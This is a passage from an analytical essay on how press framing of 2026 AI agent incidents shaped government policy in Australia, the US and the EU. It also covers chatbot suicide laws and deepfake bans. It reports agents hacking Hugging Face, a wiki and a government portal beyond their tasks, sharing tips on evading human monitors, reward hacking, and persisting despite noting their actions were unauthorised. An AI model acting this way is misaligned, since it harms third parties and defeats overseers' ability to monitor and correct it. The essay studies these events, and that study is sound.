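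That explanation is plausible, but OpenAI may have settled on it afterwards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The company was also under heavy criticism over Hugging Face at the time, which gave it a reason not to disclose a second embarrassing incident. On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six more cases and filed it under "Research" and "Safety".

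OpenAI described the Medicare incident as both misalignment and a security problem. It told the BBC that it had come across the incident while reviewing "misaligned model activity", according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. In its email to Services Australia, however, OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability". It sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours. The agency's security staff then followed the usual process for a reported vulnerability, checking that it was real and starting to fix it. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email arrived. Some of that delay was due to the email going unread. But an email that opened by saying an AI agent had broken into a government website, unprompted, would probably have reached the AI Safety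 Institute sooner.

Ministers also combined the labels. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent had engaged in "misaligned behavior", and compared the data to something behind a fairly low fence that the agent had climbed without being asked. The *Terms of Reference* for the official review, written by the prime minister's department (PM&C), used both labels, describing "mis-aligned activity" that had resulted in "a cyber incident".

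### One event, several headlines

Specialist outlets mostly described the agents in the words they use for human hackers. The agents "hack" in Coker's headline, "infiltrate" in iTnews' *Australian Medicare data portal "infiltrated" by OpenAI agent*, and "compromise" companies in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*. SecurityWeek's headline about the wiki was *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website*, even though the wiki had no security to break through. The articles often framed the incidents better than their headlines did. SC Media's reporter blamed a wrongly configured test in the opening sentence, and SecurityWeek's reporter repeated OpenAI's description of the incident as misalignment and defined the term.

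General news outlets preferred "rogue". Examples include *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, and *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026), from Fortune. The BBC also reported OpenAI as saying that its AI "went rogue". OpenAI hadn't used the word in its statement, and Fatimah quotes its chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling the event a "significant security incident". This fits poorly with a simple version of indexing, in which reporters echo their official sources. Reporters took the facts from the company but supplied the most memorable word themselves, in some cases attributing it to the company.

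The label "rogue" doesn't fully fit any of the three frames. Like the alignment-failure frame, it places the problem in the model's behaviour. But it also casts the machine as the culprit, as in Deborah Stone's stories of intent, and leaves out the training and testing decisions that a regulator could act on.

The 16 September framework gives a neater comparison, because several outlets covered one document within hours of each other. OpenAI's own title spoke of "model misalignment". The same document became:

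- "AI safety incidents" in the Axios story by Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, although the title in the browser tab read "AI misalignment incidents"
- "worrying incidents" in the headline by Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*, who kept OpenAI's term in inverted commas
- "rogue AI incidents" in the headline by Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*

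Reports used the company-conduct frame when a company had stayed silent about an incident. Nolan's wiki headline said that OpenAI had "stayed quiet about it for weeks". On Medicare, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) led with Anthony Albanese's complaint about the delay.

In Anthropic's case, a headline differed sharply from the developer's account. Chan's (2026) article in Fortune, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, described an escape. According to Anthropic, the connection to the internet was open and none of the models deliberately tried to escape. The headline would lead readers to want stronger containment, while Anthropic's post would lead them to want someone to check that the connection was closed.

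### Did the models misbehave, or do as they were told?

The liveliest argument was over what to call the Hugging Face break-in. Astral Codex Ten's post *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that it was a textbook alignment failure, and the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed. The post starts with the excuses. OpenAI had given the models a hacking test, which naturally suggests hacking. It had also turned off some of the usual guardrails and may have botched the test environment. And AIs had been finding odd ways to cheat on tests for years, so perhaps none of this was new.

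Astral Codex Ten's reply is that "only doing what it was told" is exactly what misalignment was always going to look like. The standard thought experiment has someone tell a powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible, whereupon it turns the whole world into paperclips. That AI was following instructions too. For several years critics dismissed the story because language models merely predict text in imitation of people and so have no goals that could go wrong. The blog's counter-argument runs as follows:

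1. A model trained only to predict text can answer questions but is poor at long tasks.
2. Companies want models that finish long tasks, so they add a stage of training on coding, hacking and the like, and reward success.
3. That stage teaches the model to pursue success itself, including by means its developers never intended.

On this view Hugging Face was the third step happening in public.

Other experts thought the alarm was overdone. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, said of the agent that "it was asked to do something, and it did it", though it got there by cheating. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge told Nolan that the model had pursued its assigned goal in the cleverest way it could find and "didn't deviate from that fundamental goal". He saw no sign of scheming, in which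 a model pretends to pursue one goal while working towards another. The computer scientist Cal Newport was also sceptical of reading the incident as an alignment problem.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, agreed that the model had no malicious goal but disputed that it had simply done its job. He said hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to complete the task.

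Much of this disagreement is about the meaning of "misalignment". Astral Codex Ten and Ó hÉigeartaigh largely agree that OpenAI assigned a goal and the model pursued it by means nobody wanted. The break-in was misalignment by the usual definition, which includes unintended means. Nolan's article treats this kind of cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, as a milder form of misalignment. People who reserve the word for a machine with secret plans would not apply it to the break-in, even if they accepted every fact in the report.

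Whether anything like concealment occurred is a question of fact, not wording. When Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke on 22 July, the evidence was a day-old company blog post. The wiki posts came out six weeks later and showed agents sharing tips on avoiding human monitors, which is harder to describe as mere overeagerness. Astral Codex Ten also mentions an earlier Anthropic test in which researchers reading a model's internal activity found it considering how to cover its tracks after it came across an answer key. Neither example shows a model with a long-term plan of its own, but both make it harder to say that the models just did what they were told.

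### Plain carelessness

A second group of critics focused more on the people running the test than on the model's motives. Woodward said it was "probably slightly reckless in some ways" to let things get that far. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI at Meta, thought the test was normal practice but said OpenAI should have cut its test environment off from the outside world. Stephen Casper of Harvard was surprised that the company had only just announced monitoring of an agent's whole sequence of actions, because he had assumed it was already doing that.

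OpenAI's August account supplied ammunition to both camps. On the side of carelessness:

- An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission as early as late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what that meant.
- The monitoring software that OpenAI used on much of its other work was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face.
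- In a later experiment, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the ordinary ChatGPT product.

There is also substantial evidence of a problem in training. Attempts to cheat by probing the test environment became more common during a training run that helped produce the research model. The training then rewarded these attempts, which OpenAI thinks may have encouraged the model to do the same at Hugging Face. The agents also tended not to give up. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these accounted for 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed with one another. One agent wrote that its actions were "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Others refused to take part, which suggests that the information needed to refuse was available.

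The hundredfold drop is the best single piece of evidence for the carelessness account, but it can also be read against it. If a model behaves well only when its instructions and the software around it are right, its good behaviour comes partly from them. Both accounts seem to be true of the Hugging Face incident, in which training produced a model inclined to cheat and weak containment let the cheating reach another company. Naming a single cause requires deciding which failure should have been fixed first, and OpenAI said it was working on both.

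Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research investigated the incident independently, but OpenAI set the terms. Nolan reports that their review covered roughly the week of the break-in, left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued afterwards, and allowed only a few days on site. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared it to investigating a plane crash after someone had destroyed the wreckage. David Krueger of the University of Montreal added that groups like METR depend on the companies for access and have to weigh how hard to push. The complaint is fair, and it matters for judging whether rules are misdirected. The judgement that the 1,500-hour rule missed the cause of the Colgan crash, for example, rests on a report by the NTSB, which was independent of the airline.

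### Anthropic's version

Anthropic blamed its own carelessness for its three incidents, calling them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. The company said that the models had every reason to believe the systems they found were part of the exercise, because Anthropic had told them so. It added that the models used simple techniques and never pursued a goal of their own, and that the newest of the three stopped when it realised that its target was real.

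That label seems a little generous given the rest of Anthropic's account. Claude Opus 4.7 worked out in all four of its runs that it was inside a real company's systems, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Another model, Mythos 5, correctly noted that its plan would amount to a real attack if the internet connection were real, then wrongly concluded that the connection was simulated. Code that it published ran on 15 real machines. Anthropic conceded that the lengths the model went to "fall short of ideal behavior" and promised more training to address this, which is a remedy for an alignment problem.

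Anthropic also had a reason to prefer its label, since a badly configured test is easier to fix than a badly trained product, and its post contrasts the case with OpenAI's at some length. The contrast still has some merit, because OpenAI's models had to defeat a barrier, whereas Anthropic's used access that somebody had left open while telling them it wasn't real.

### Was it publicity?

A more cynical reading is that OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident to show off. A company that sells AI to security teams benefits when people hear how well its models can hack. OpenAI did show off a little in its July statement, where it credited the models with "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" and invited other defenders to apply for access to them.

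The facts mostly count against the theory that OpenAI issued its July statement for publicity. Hugging Face had already gone public and told the police, so OpenAI had to choose between admitting its role and waiting for somebody to uncover it, a possibility that Astral Codex Ten also raises. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which would be an expensive step to take for publicity. It also said nothing about the wiki, which would have produced more stories about startlingly resourceful agents. Publicity may explain some of the statement's adjectives, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI issued the statement.

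### Has anyone counted?

The headlines above show that each frame appeared somewhere in 2026, but not how common any of them was, and anyone picking headlines by hand will tend to pick the vivid ones. Measuring how common each frame was would require drawing a proper sample of stories and coding the cause and the remedy in each, as McGinty and her colleagues did for opioids.

The existing records of AI incidents would be a poor basis for counting them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that finds AI incidents in news reports, and software writes the entries. The wiki affair has at least three entries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the episode to May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts it in spring 2024. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate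 Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) merges it with the attack on Hugging Face. Anyone counting entries would find three incidents in a week where there had been one, which had started that May.

The monitor also reproduces media framing along with facts. Its summary of the Anthropic case, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026), correctly mentions a misconfiguration but then warns of AI systems "escaping test environments", the account that Chan's headline gave and Anthropic denied. Researchers who treated such entries as a neutral record to check press coverage against would be comparing the coverage with itself. Trends in media-reported incidents, which an OECD study examined in 2026, call for the same caution because the number of reports rises when journalists become more interested as well as when AI does more harm.

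A non-profit organisation runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, usually a news story, and editors group the reports about one event under a single number. Stanford University's AI Index used the database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than the year before. That count is a flawed measure of harm, but the database is useful for studying framing because it groups different stories about the same event.

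METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies on companies' own accounts instead of the press. An AI agent searched companies' public documents for cases of agents misbehaving. The report includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with its models), three from an OpenAI blog post, and two that companies shared anonymously. This method avoids press framing but makes the company that discloses the most look the most dangerous. METR also warns that there may be worse incidents that companies never reported or never noticed. The wiki and Medicare cases, from that spring and early summer, suggest that the warning was sound.

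Research on AI news in general is better developed. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), by Mowafak Allaham, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos, compares coverage of AI's risks in 27 countries. Risks to society came up most, followed by legal and rights-related risks. Existential risks were near the bottom, just above environmental ones, and the balance varied with an outlet's politics. The study gives only a baseline, because it predates the summer of 2026 and doesn't measure whom a story blames when something has gone wrong.

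Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen read 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets in 2018. Nearly 60% were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. If that still held in 2026, companies would normally be the first to describe their own accidents.

In the four incidents, the focus of early headlines loosely tracked who gave the first account. Where a company did, as Anthropic did and as OpenAI did of its role at Hugging Face, the early headlines were about what the models had done. Where outsiders broke the news, as researchers and Reuters did with the wiki and Albanese did with Medicare, more of the headlines were about what OpenAI had failed to say. But those were also the two cases in which OpenAI had kept quiet for weeks, so the reporters may just have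 been describing the facts.

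## Did governments answer AI incidents according to how they were described?

Australia offers the best chance to check, because the terms of reference for its review of the Medicare breach described the event as an "AI-driven cyber incident" in the title and as the result of "mis-aligned activity" in the text. An official who went by the title would have advised on network defences and breach notices, while one who went by the text would have advised on testing models.

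The reviewers suggested some measures that fit each label, and a possible new crime that doesn't follow from either. How much the labels affected the government's response depends on what it would have done anyway.

### Australia's plans before the breach

The Australian government had already drafted and dropped AI safety rules. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including risk management, testing and conformity assessments. Its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, relied on existing laws instead, with a new AI Safety Institute to help find gaps in them. Its *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), from April, still listed "ongoing review and adaptation of laws" among the ways to keep Australians safe.

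On 15 July 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced AI legislation on other subjects: data centres' use of power and water, and copyright protection, according to The Jakarta Post's *Australian PM says to enact laws to govern AI* (2026). The Express Tribune took its headline, *'We should not treat AI as a threat'* (2026), from his remarks that day. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in the next day.

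Security officials had separate plans. The Australian Government's *Policy Advisory*, written for departments under the protective security rules, warned that frontier AI would make old systems and known weaknesses more dangerous and create a "vulnerability storm". On 23 June, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported a joint warning about AI-powered cyber attacks. At the time, nobody in Canberra knew that OpenAI's agent had got into the Medicare portal four days earlier.

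As their first response to the breach, ministers told departments within a week to urgently review the cybersecurity of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). This is the remedy the security-breach frame recommends, but the security officials' advisory had already asked for it, so the label may only have sped up the review.

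The announcement of 10 November was a much bigger change. Albanese promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, and mandatory protections in a bill due in 2027. Reports of the July plan mention nothing similar. The Medicare breach is the obvious explanation, but not the only possible one. Parliament had already set up a bipartisan committee on AI in August, after the public learned of the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's three incidents but before anyone outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach.

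### Sorting the recommendations

PM&C ran the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the signals intelligence agency), the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. The government published the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November and accepted all of them. It withheld the report itself, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

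Two press accounts, Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), describe nine proposals in enough detail to sort them by frame.

| Proposal | Frame it fits |
|---|---|
| Consider compulsory reporting, to a deadline, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents | Security breach and alignment failure |
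| Explore protections for developers who report incidents and near misses early | Security breach and alignment failure |
| Strengthen agencies' basic cyber defences | Security breach |
| Make fewer government systems reachable from the internet | Security breach |
| Work out what the AI Safety Institute needs for research and for evaluating models | Alignment failure |
| Consider criminal penalties for companies, including a "failure to prevent" offence | Company conduct |
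| Train agency staff in AI | None |
| Encourage frontier developers to do research, training and safety work in Australia | None |
| Check by the end of 2026 how AI affects the hazards in national crisis plans | None |

Of the nine proposals, four fit the security-breach frame, three fit the alignment-failure frame and one fits the company-conduct frame. Two proposals fit two frames each, and three fit none. The tally leans towards security, as one would expect from the review's title, but only slightly.

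The nine items are a rough sample of the 18 recommendations. Some may be parts of the same recommendation, and reporters had picked them out as newsworthy. The terms of reference also called for advice on escalation within government and on sharing information between agencies, so many of the other recommendations are probably about administrative procedure. A full count would likely put more recommendations in the "none" and security categories.

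The recommendations also commit the government to less than the headlines implied. The wording on reporting and criminal law is limited to "consider" and "explore". EconoTimes points out that the review sets no reporting rule or start date.

### Where the words came from

"Misaligned" is the one term that can be traced most of the way from a description of an incident to a proposed rule. OpenAI used it for the incident, the terms of reference repeated it, and recommendation 3 covers "misaligned behaviour". Most newspapers used "hack" and "rogue". Albanese's media release followed them, blaming "a rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites, but the reporting proposal used OpenAI's term. The term probably reached the recommendation through OpenAI's contacts with officials, and newspapers need not have played any part.

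Having the AI Safety Institute on the review team must have helped too. Its staff work on model behaviour and would know why "unauthorised access" is too narrow. But they heard about the incident several days after the signals directorate did. If PM&C had left the matter with the agencies that were told first, the text might not have included "misaligned behaviour".

Other parts drew on existing Australian law. The proposed protection for companies that report early follows the "Limited Use" rules in Australia's Cyber Security Act of 2024, which restrict what the government may do with information that a hacked company volunteers. The "failure to prevent" offence follows one that Australia created for foreign bribery in 2024. Under that model, prosecutors don't have to show that managers ordered the wrongdoing, and the company's defence is that it took adequate precautions. The AI version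 would apply where a company develops a model that "engages in harmful conduct" and fails to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm.

News coverage most plausibly influenced the government's response on the question of delay. Press reports had led with how long OpenAI took to tell anyone, the media release called the disclosure "inadequate", and the planned regulator could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government. But the complaint came from Albanese, and the reporters were quoting him. Emails and texts that Information Age reviewed also show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The terms of reference mention existing work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents, so a reporting duty may have been coming anyway.

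### Six duties and one unanswered question

The Australian government is considering six obligations for AI companies. Keeping security controls in place through development and deployment addresses security breaches, while managing serious risks and allowing independent evaluation address alignment failures. Notifying the government quickly and publishing safety and security frameworks would suit either kind of incident. The sixth obligation is to keep up with new standards. Penalties for breaking any of the six would address company conduct. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the AI Safety Institute would do the independent evaluations.

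Much of this resembles the shelved guardrails of 2024, which also included risk management and testing. Prompt notice to the government, the obligation most closely tied to what happened with Medicare, was not among those ten headings. On this evidence, the breach revived an old plan and added a notification duty and perhaps a criminal offence. That fits Kingdon's account, in which a policy already exists and is adopted when a suitable problem arises, better than the idea that headlines determined the rules.

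Ministers described the breach inconsistently. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, justified criminal law reform by saying nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded", which likens the developer to the owner of a dangerous weapon. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the unpublished report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections", six weeks after the order to review outdated systems. Albanese called the direct implications minor. Several Australian AI experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted, but it will face no criminal penalty. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether that was because the company had not technically broken the law.

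The parliamentary committee provides a useful comparison, because its members answered the same incident after the same coverage. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) summarises the letter that the committee sent Albanese on 12 October. It wanted the government to:

- put independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents
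- give security agencies early access to new models, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia
- review the protection of government data immediately
- review copyright settings, so that creators control the use of their work and get paid for it

In response to the same event and the same headlines, officials had proposed a reporting duty and possible prosecutions, whereas the committee proposed resident inspectors and a licence condition. They agreed more on institutions. The committee's final report, which came two weeks after Albanese's announcement and made more than 40 recommendations, also included a new safety regulator, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Copyright had nothing to do with Medicare, but it was in the July plan, the October letter and the final report, as an issue with an organised constituency can stay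 on the agenda without an incident.

### The American government moved first

In the United States, the strongest government action of 2026 came before any of the four incidents was public. An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top AI models up to 30 days before release, but disclaimed any licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as a licensing system in practice.

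The American controls on model releases came before the Hugging Face break-in, which began around 10 July. Descriptions of the break-in, including "rogue AI" headlines, therefore cannot have caused them.

The June episode comes closer to securitisation than the renaming of either safety institute did. Officials used a power designed for sensitive exports, without a new statute, to make a company pull a product. In November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. The Copenhagen School lists both secrecy and a departure from the usual procedures as features of securitisation. The theory also requires an audience to accept a claim of threat, and it is harder to say whether Congress or the public ever did.

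Congress came later and has passed nothing. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood in early December.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| Distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

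All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. These are mostly remedies for an alignment failure, though officials worried about criminals or foreign states using a capable model would want them too. None is mainly a cybersecurity bill, despite the headlines about hacking.

The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act looks the most like a response to the summer's incidents. Its phrase "unintended actions against third parties" fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, and a drafter thinking only about chemical weapons would have had little reason to write it. This is a guess from the wording. Comparing Trahan's revised bill with its earlier version would be a better test, because it would show what the drafters changed after the incidents and what they had already wanted.

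### Brussels already had the powers

The European Union finished its AI Act in 2024, two years before the Hugging Face break-in. The Act's timetable gave the European Commission its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the break-in. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) explains that from that date the Commission could evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

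By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. Here an incident can influence whom officials investigate and what they ask, but the law they rely on dates from 2024. Similarly, after Cambridge Analytica, an earlier settlement with Facebook determined what the Federal Trade Commission could punish.

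Anthropic worked hard to distinguish its three incidents from OpenAI's, but as far as the reports show, the Commission asked both companies about the same subjects. The distinction may still matter for fines.

Whether the companies' internal testing counts as research could decide the case, though journalists hardly discussed it. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this testing. If they are right, it makes no difference whether the public thinks of the break-in as a hack or as misalignment. OpenAI can point out that it never planned to release the model that did most of the damage, and the Commission can point out that a released model also took part.

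### Chatbots and suicide

Two other harms reached legislators as dangers to users, with no hacking involved, and here the link between description and law is tighter.

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of intense conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Few people heard about his death until October, when his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and newspapers across the country covered the case. In January 2025 the California state senator Steve Padilla introduced Senate Bill 243 on companion chatbots, and Garcia campaigned for it.

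People often connect the law with another death, that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT. Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in late August. The state senate had already passed the bill in June, so his case can't have prompted it. But the case probably helped the bill pass its final votes in September, as did an August Reuters report that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to hold "sensual" conversations with children.

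Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of companion chatbots must:

1. tell users that they are talking to a machine, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
2. keep a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide, and refer users at risk to crisis services
3. remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break, and take steps to keep sexually explicit images from them
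4. report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, starting in July 2027

People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages per violation. Nearly every provision follows from describing the problem as a vulnerable child alone with a machine that doesn't stop when it should.

The deaths could also have been described as alignment failures. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its model's safety training could degrade over long conversations, and a few months earlier it had withdrawn a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too readily. Both problems fit that description. A legislature that saw the deaths this way might have asked for tests of how models behave after several hours with a distressed teenager. SB 243 does not require such tests before release. An early version of the bill came closer, with outside audits and a ban on rewarding users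 at unpredictable intervals to keep them talking. Legislators removed both provisions during amendment, and some children's groups withdrew their support over the changes.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of encouraging things like self-harm. Technology companies had lobbied hard against the bill, and Newsom said it might amount to a total ban for minors. Both bills responded to the same deaths, described in the same way, so the description can't explain why only one became law. Although the description gave the bills their subject, the contest between children's groups and industry settled how strict the rules would be.

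Other officials applied existing laws to the danger to users. Bot Mutiny reports that Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had violated consumer protection and children's online safety laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe. A prosecutor enforcing a consumer law tends to treat an incident as false advertising, much as an agency enforcing a breach law tends to treat it as an intrusion.

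### A ban inside a bill to loosen the rules

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X discovered that its chatbot, Grok, would edit photographs of real women to remove their clothes. Some of the pictures appeared to show children. The scandal ran for weeks in many countries, and on 26 January the European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act, an existing law on online platforms.

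The AI Act did not ban such tools. Two months earlier the European Commission had proposed an amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, to simplify the Act and delay parts of it, but it contained no ban either. The European Parliament and the member states added one during negotiations. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, and the Commission announced in December that the ban on "nudification" apps had started to apply. The ban also covers AI-generated material showing child sexual abuse.

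This is the clearest case of an incident changing a legal text. The proposal written before the scandal and the law adopted after it differ on exactly the point the scandal was about. A 2024 EU directive already required member states, by June 2027, to make it a crime to create and share sexual deepfakes without consent. That directive describes the problem as something a man does to a woman with software, and it punishes the man. In the Grok case, newspapers were writing about a famous company, and the ban applies to the tool.

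The amendment also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay got far less coverage than the ban. The bill banned a harm with photographs and named victims within a year, while postponing rules on a harm that people experience as rejection letters. Droughts fared worse than earthquakes in Eisensee and Strömberg's study for similar reasons. But the Commission had proposed the delay before the Grok scandal, so the scandal did not cause it.

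### Descriptions and instruments side by side

| Incident | Dominant description | Lead institution | Policy instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Rogue agent hacks a government site; the company stays quiet | Australian prime minister's department, with cyber agencies and the AI Safety Institute | Planned: regulator, reporting duty, penalties, possible criminal offence |
| Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests, in Europe | Agents escape and hack other systems | European Commission | Questions, and reportedly investigations, under the 2024 AI Act |
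| Same incidents, in the United States | Same | Congress, with the proposed regulator in the Commerce Department | Proposed: evaluations, power to block models, liability in one draft |
| German wiki | Agents take over a site; the company stays quiet | OpenAI | The company's own disclosure framework |
| Suicides linked to chatbots | Danger to children | California legislature | Safety protocols, disclosure, right to sue |
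| Sexualised deepfakes | Abuse of women and children | European Parliament and member states | Ban on the tools |

In the last two rows, governments' responses closely match the descriptions, with child protection for a danger to children and prohibition for abuse. In the rows about agents, they match poorly. Reporters used the language of hacking for all of these incidents, but only Australia's orders about old computer systems look like the standard response to a hack.

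One reason may be that everyone agreed on how to describe the deepfakes, and almost everyone agreed on the suicides. Nobody argued that Grok's pictures were a configuration error. The agent incidents, however, were described in several ways within days, and competing frames tend to weaken each other. It is also easier to write a rule against an identifiable product than against a tendency a model acquires in training.

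A few rows picked for their fame prove little, of course. Somebody choosing cases to show a match could find six that match.

### Studies of hundreds of incidents

Two groups of researchers have studied responses to large collections of incidents. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database on 10 March 2025 and the 4,743 press reports attached to them. They recorded whether the developer and the deployer (the organisation that put the system to use) were known, and sorted the people harmed into eight groups, such as users, employees and the general public. They then closely examined the 48 incidents in which someone allegedly responsible had made an official public response.

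Knowing whom to blame did not bring more accountability. Many incidents in which a big technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses. Demand for a response, and for legislation, was greatest when the developer or deployer was unknown, and most of those cases were deepfakes.

Theories that start from blame don't easily explain why the incidents with no nameable company were the ones that made people call for a law. People may turn to legislators when there is nobody to sue. The victim of an anonymous deepfake has no defendant, whereas someone harmed by a large company's product at least knows whom to sue. The American Take It Down Act of May 2025 is consistent with this explanation. It punishes whoever publishes intimate images without consent and makes platforms remove them within 48 hours, and a prosecutor can use it without knowing which program made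 the picture.

Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. The 2026 incidents fit this pattern fairly well. Hugging Face got an outside inquiry and an Australian government insurance agency got a cabinet-level review, while the volunteers who run DseWiki got no warning.

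In this study, "response" means a statement from the developer or deployer, so the study measures calls for legislation in the press rather than laws. After the database began recording responses, only 5.8% of new incidents had one. A handful of people, several of them editors of the database, submitted many of the reports, and Richards and colleagues say that sampling bias heavily affects the statistics.

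Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, went for scale. They collected 9,705 entries from the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor and a third repository called AIAAIC, with one news article for each entry. A language model extracted whatever actions the article reported, and the researchers managed to classify the responses in 6,893 entries. They started from an existing list of ways to reduce AI risks, compiled at MIT, and found that it lacked much of what people do after something has gone wrong. They added four categories:

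- correcting or restricting the system
- legal, regulatory and enforcement action
- financial and market measures
- avoidance and denial

Response types in these new categories made up 37% of all labels in two of the repositories and 42% in the OECD's. Between 77% and 81% of the classified entries had at least one.

Lawsuits, suspensions and denials commonly follow AI incidents, but a regulator who reads only the standard list of technical safeguards would miss them. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial can prolong the harm by delaying information that regulators and courts need. OpenAI's weeks of silence about Medicare had the same effect, though they were not a denial.

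Duplicate entries may skew the percentages. Almost two thirds of the labels come from the OECD's monitor, which had listed the wiki affair three times, and some events must appear in all three repositories. The researchers recorded what articles reported and did not check whether promised measures happened.

Neither study coded how the articles described the cause, so neither can show whether stories about a "breach" lead to rules about breaches. Popchanovska and colleagues also had only one article per entry, so they could not have compared two descriptions of the same event. The AI Incident Database could support that comparison, since some of its incidents have as many as 58 reports, but nobody seems to have tried it.

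### What officials had to hand, and who asked

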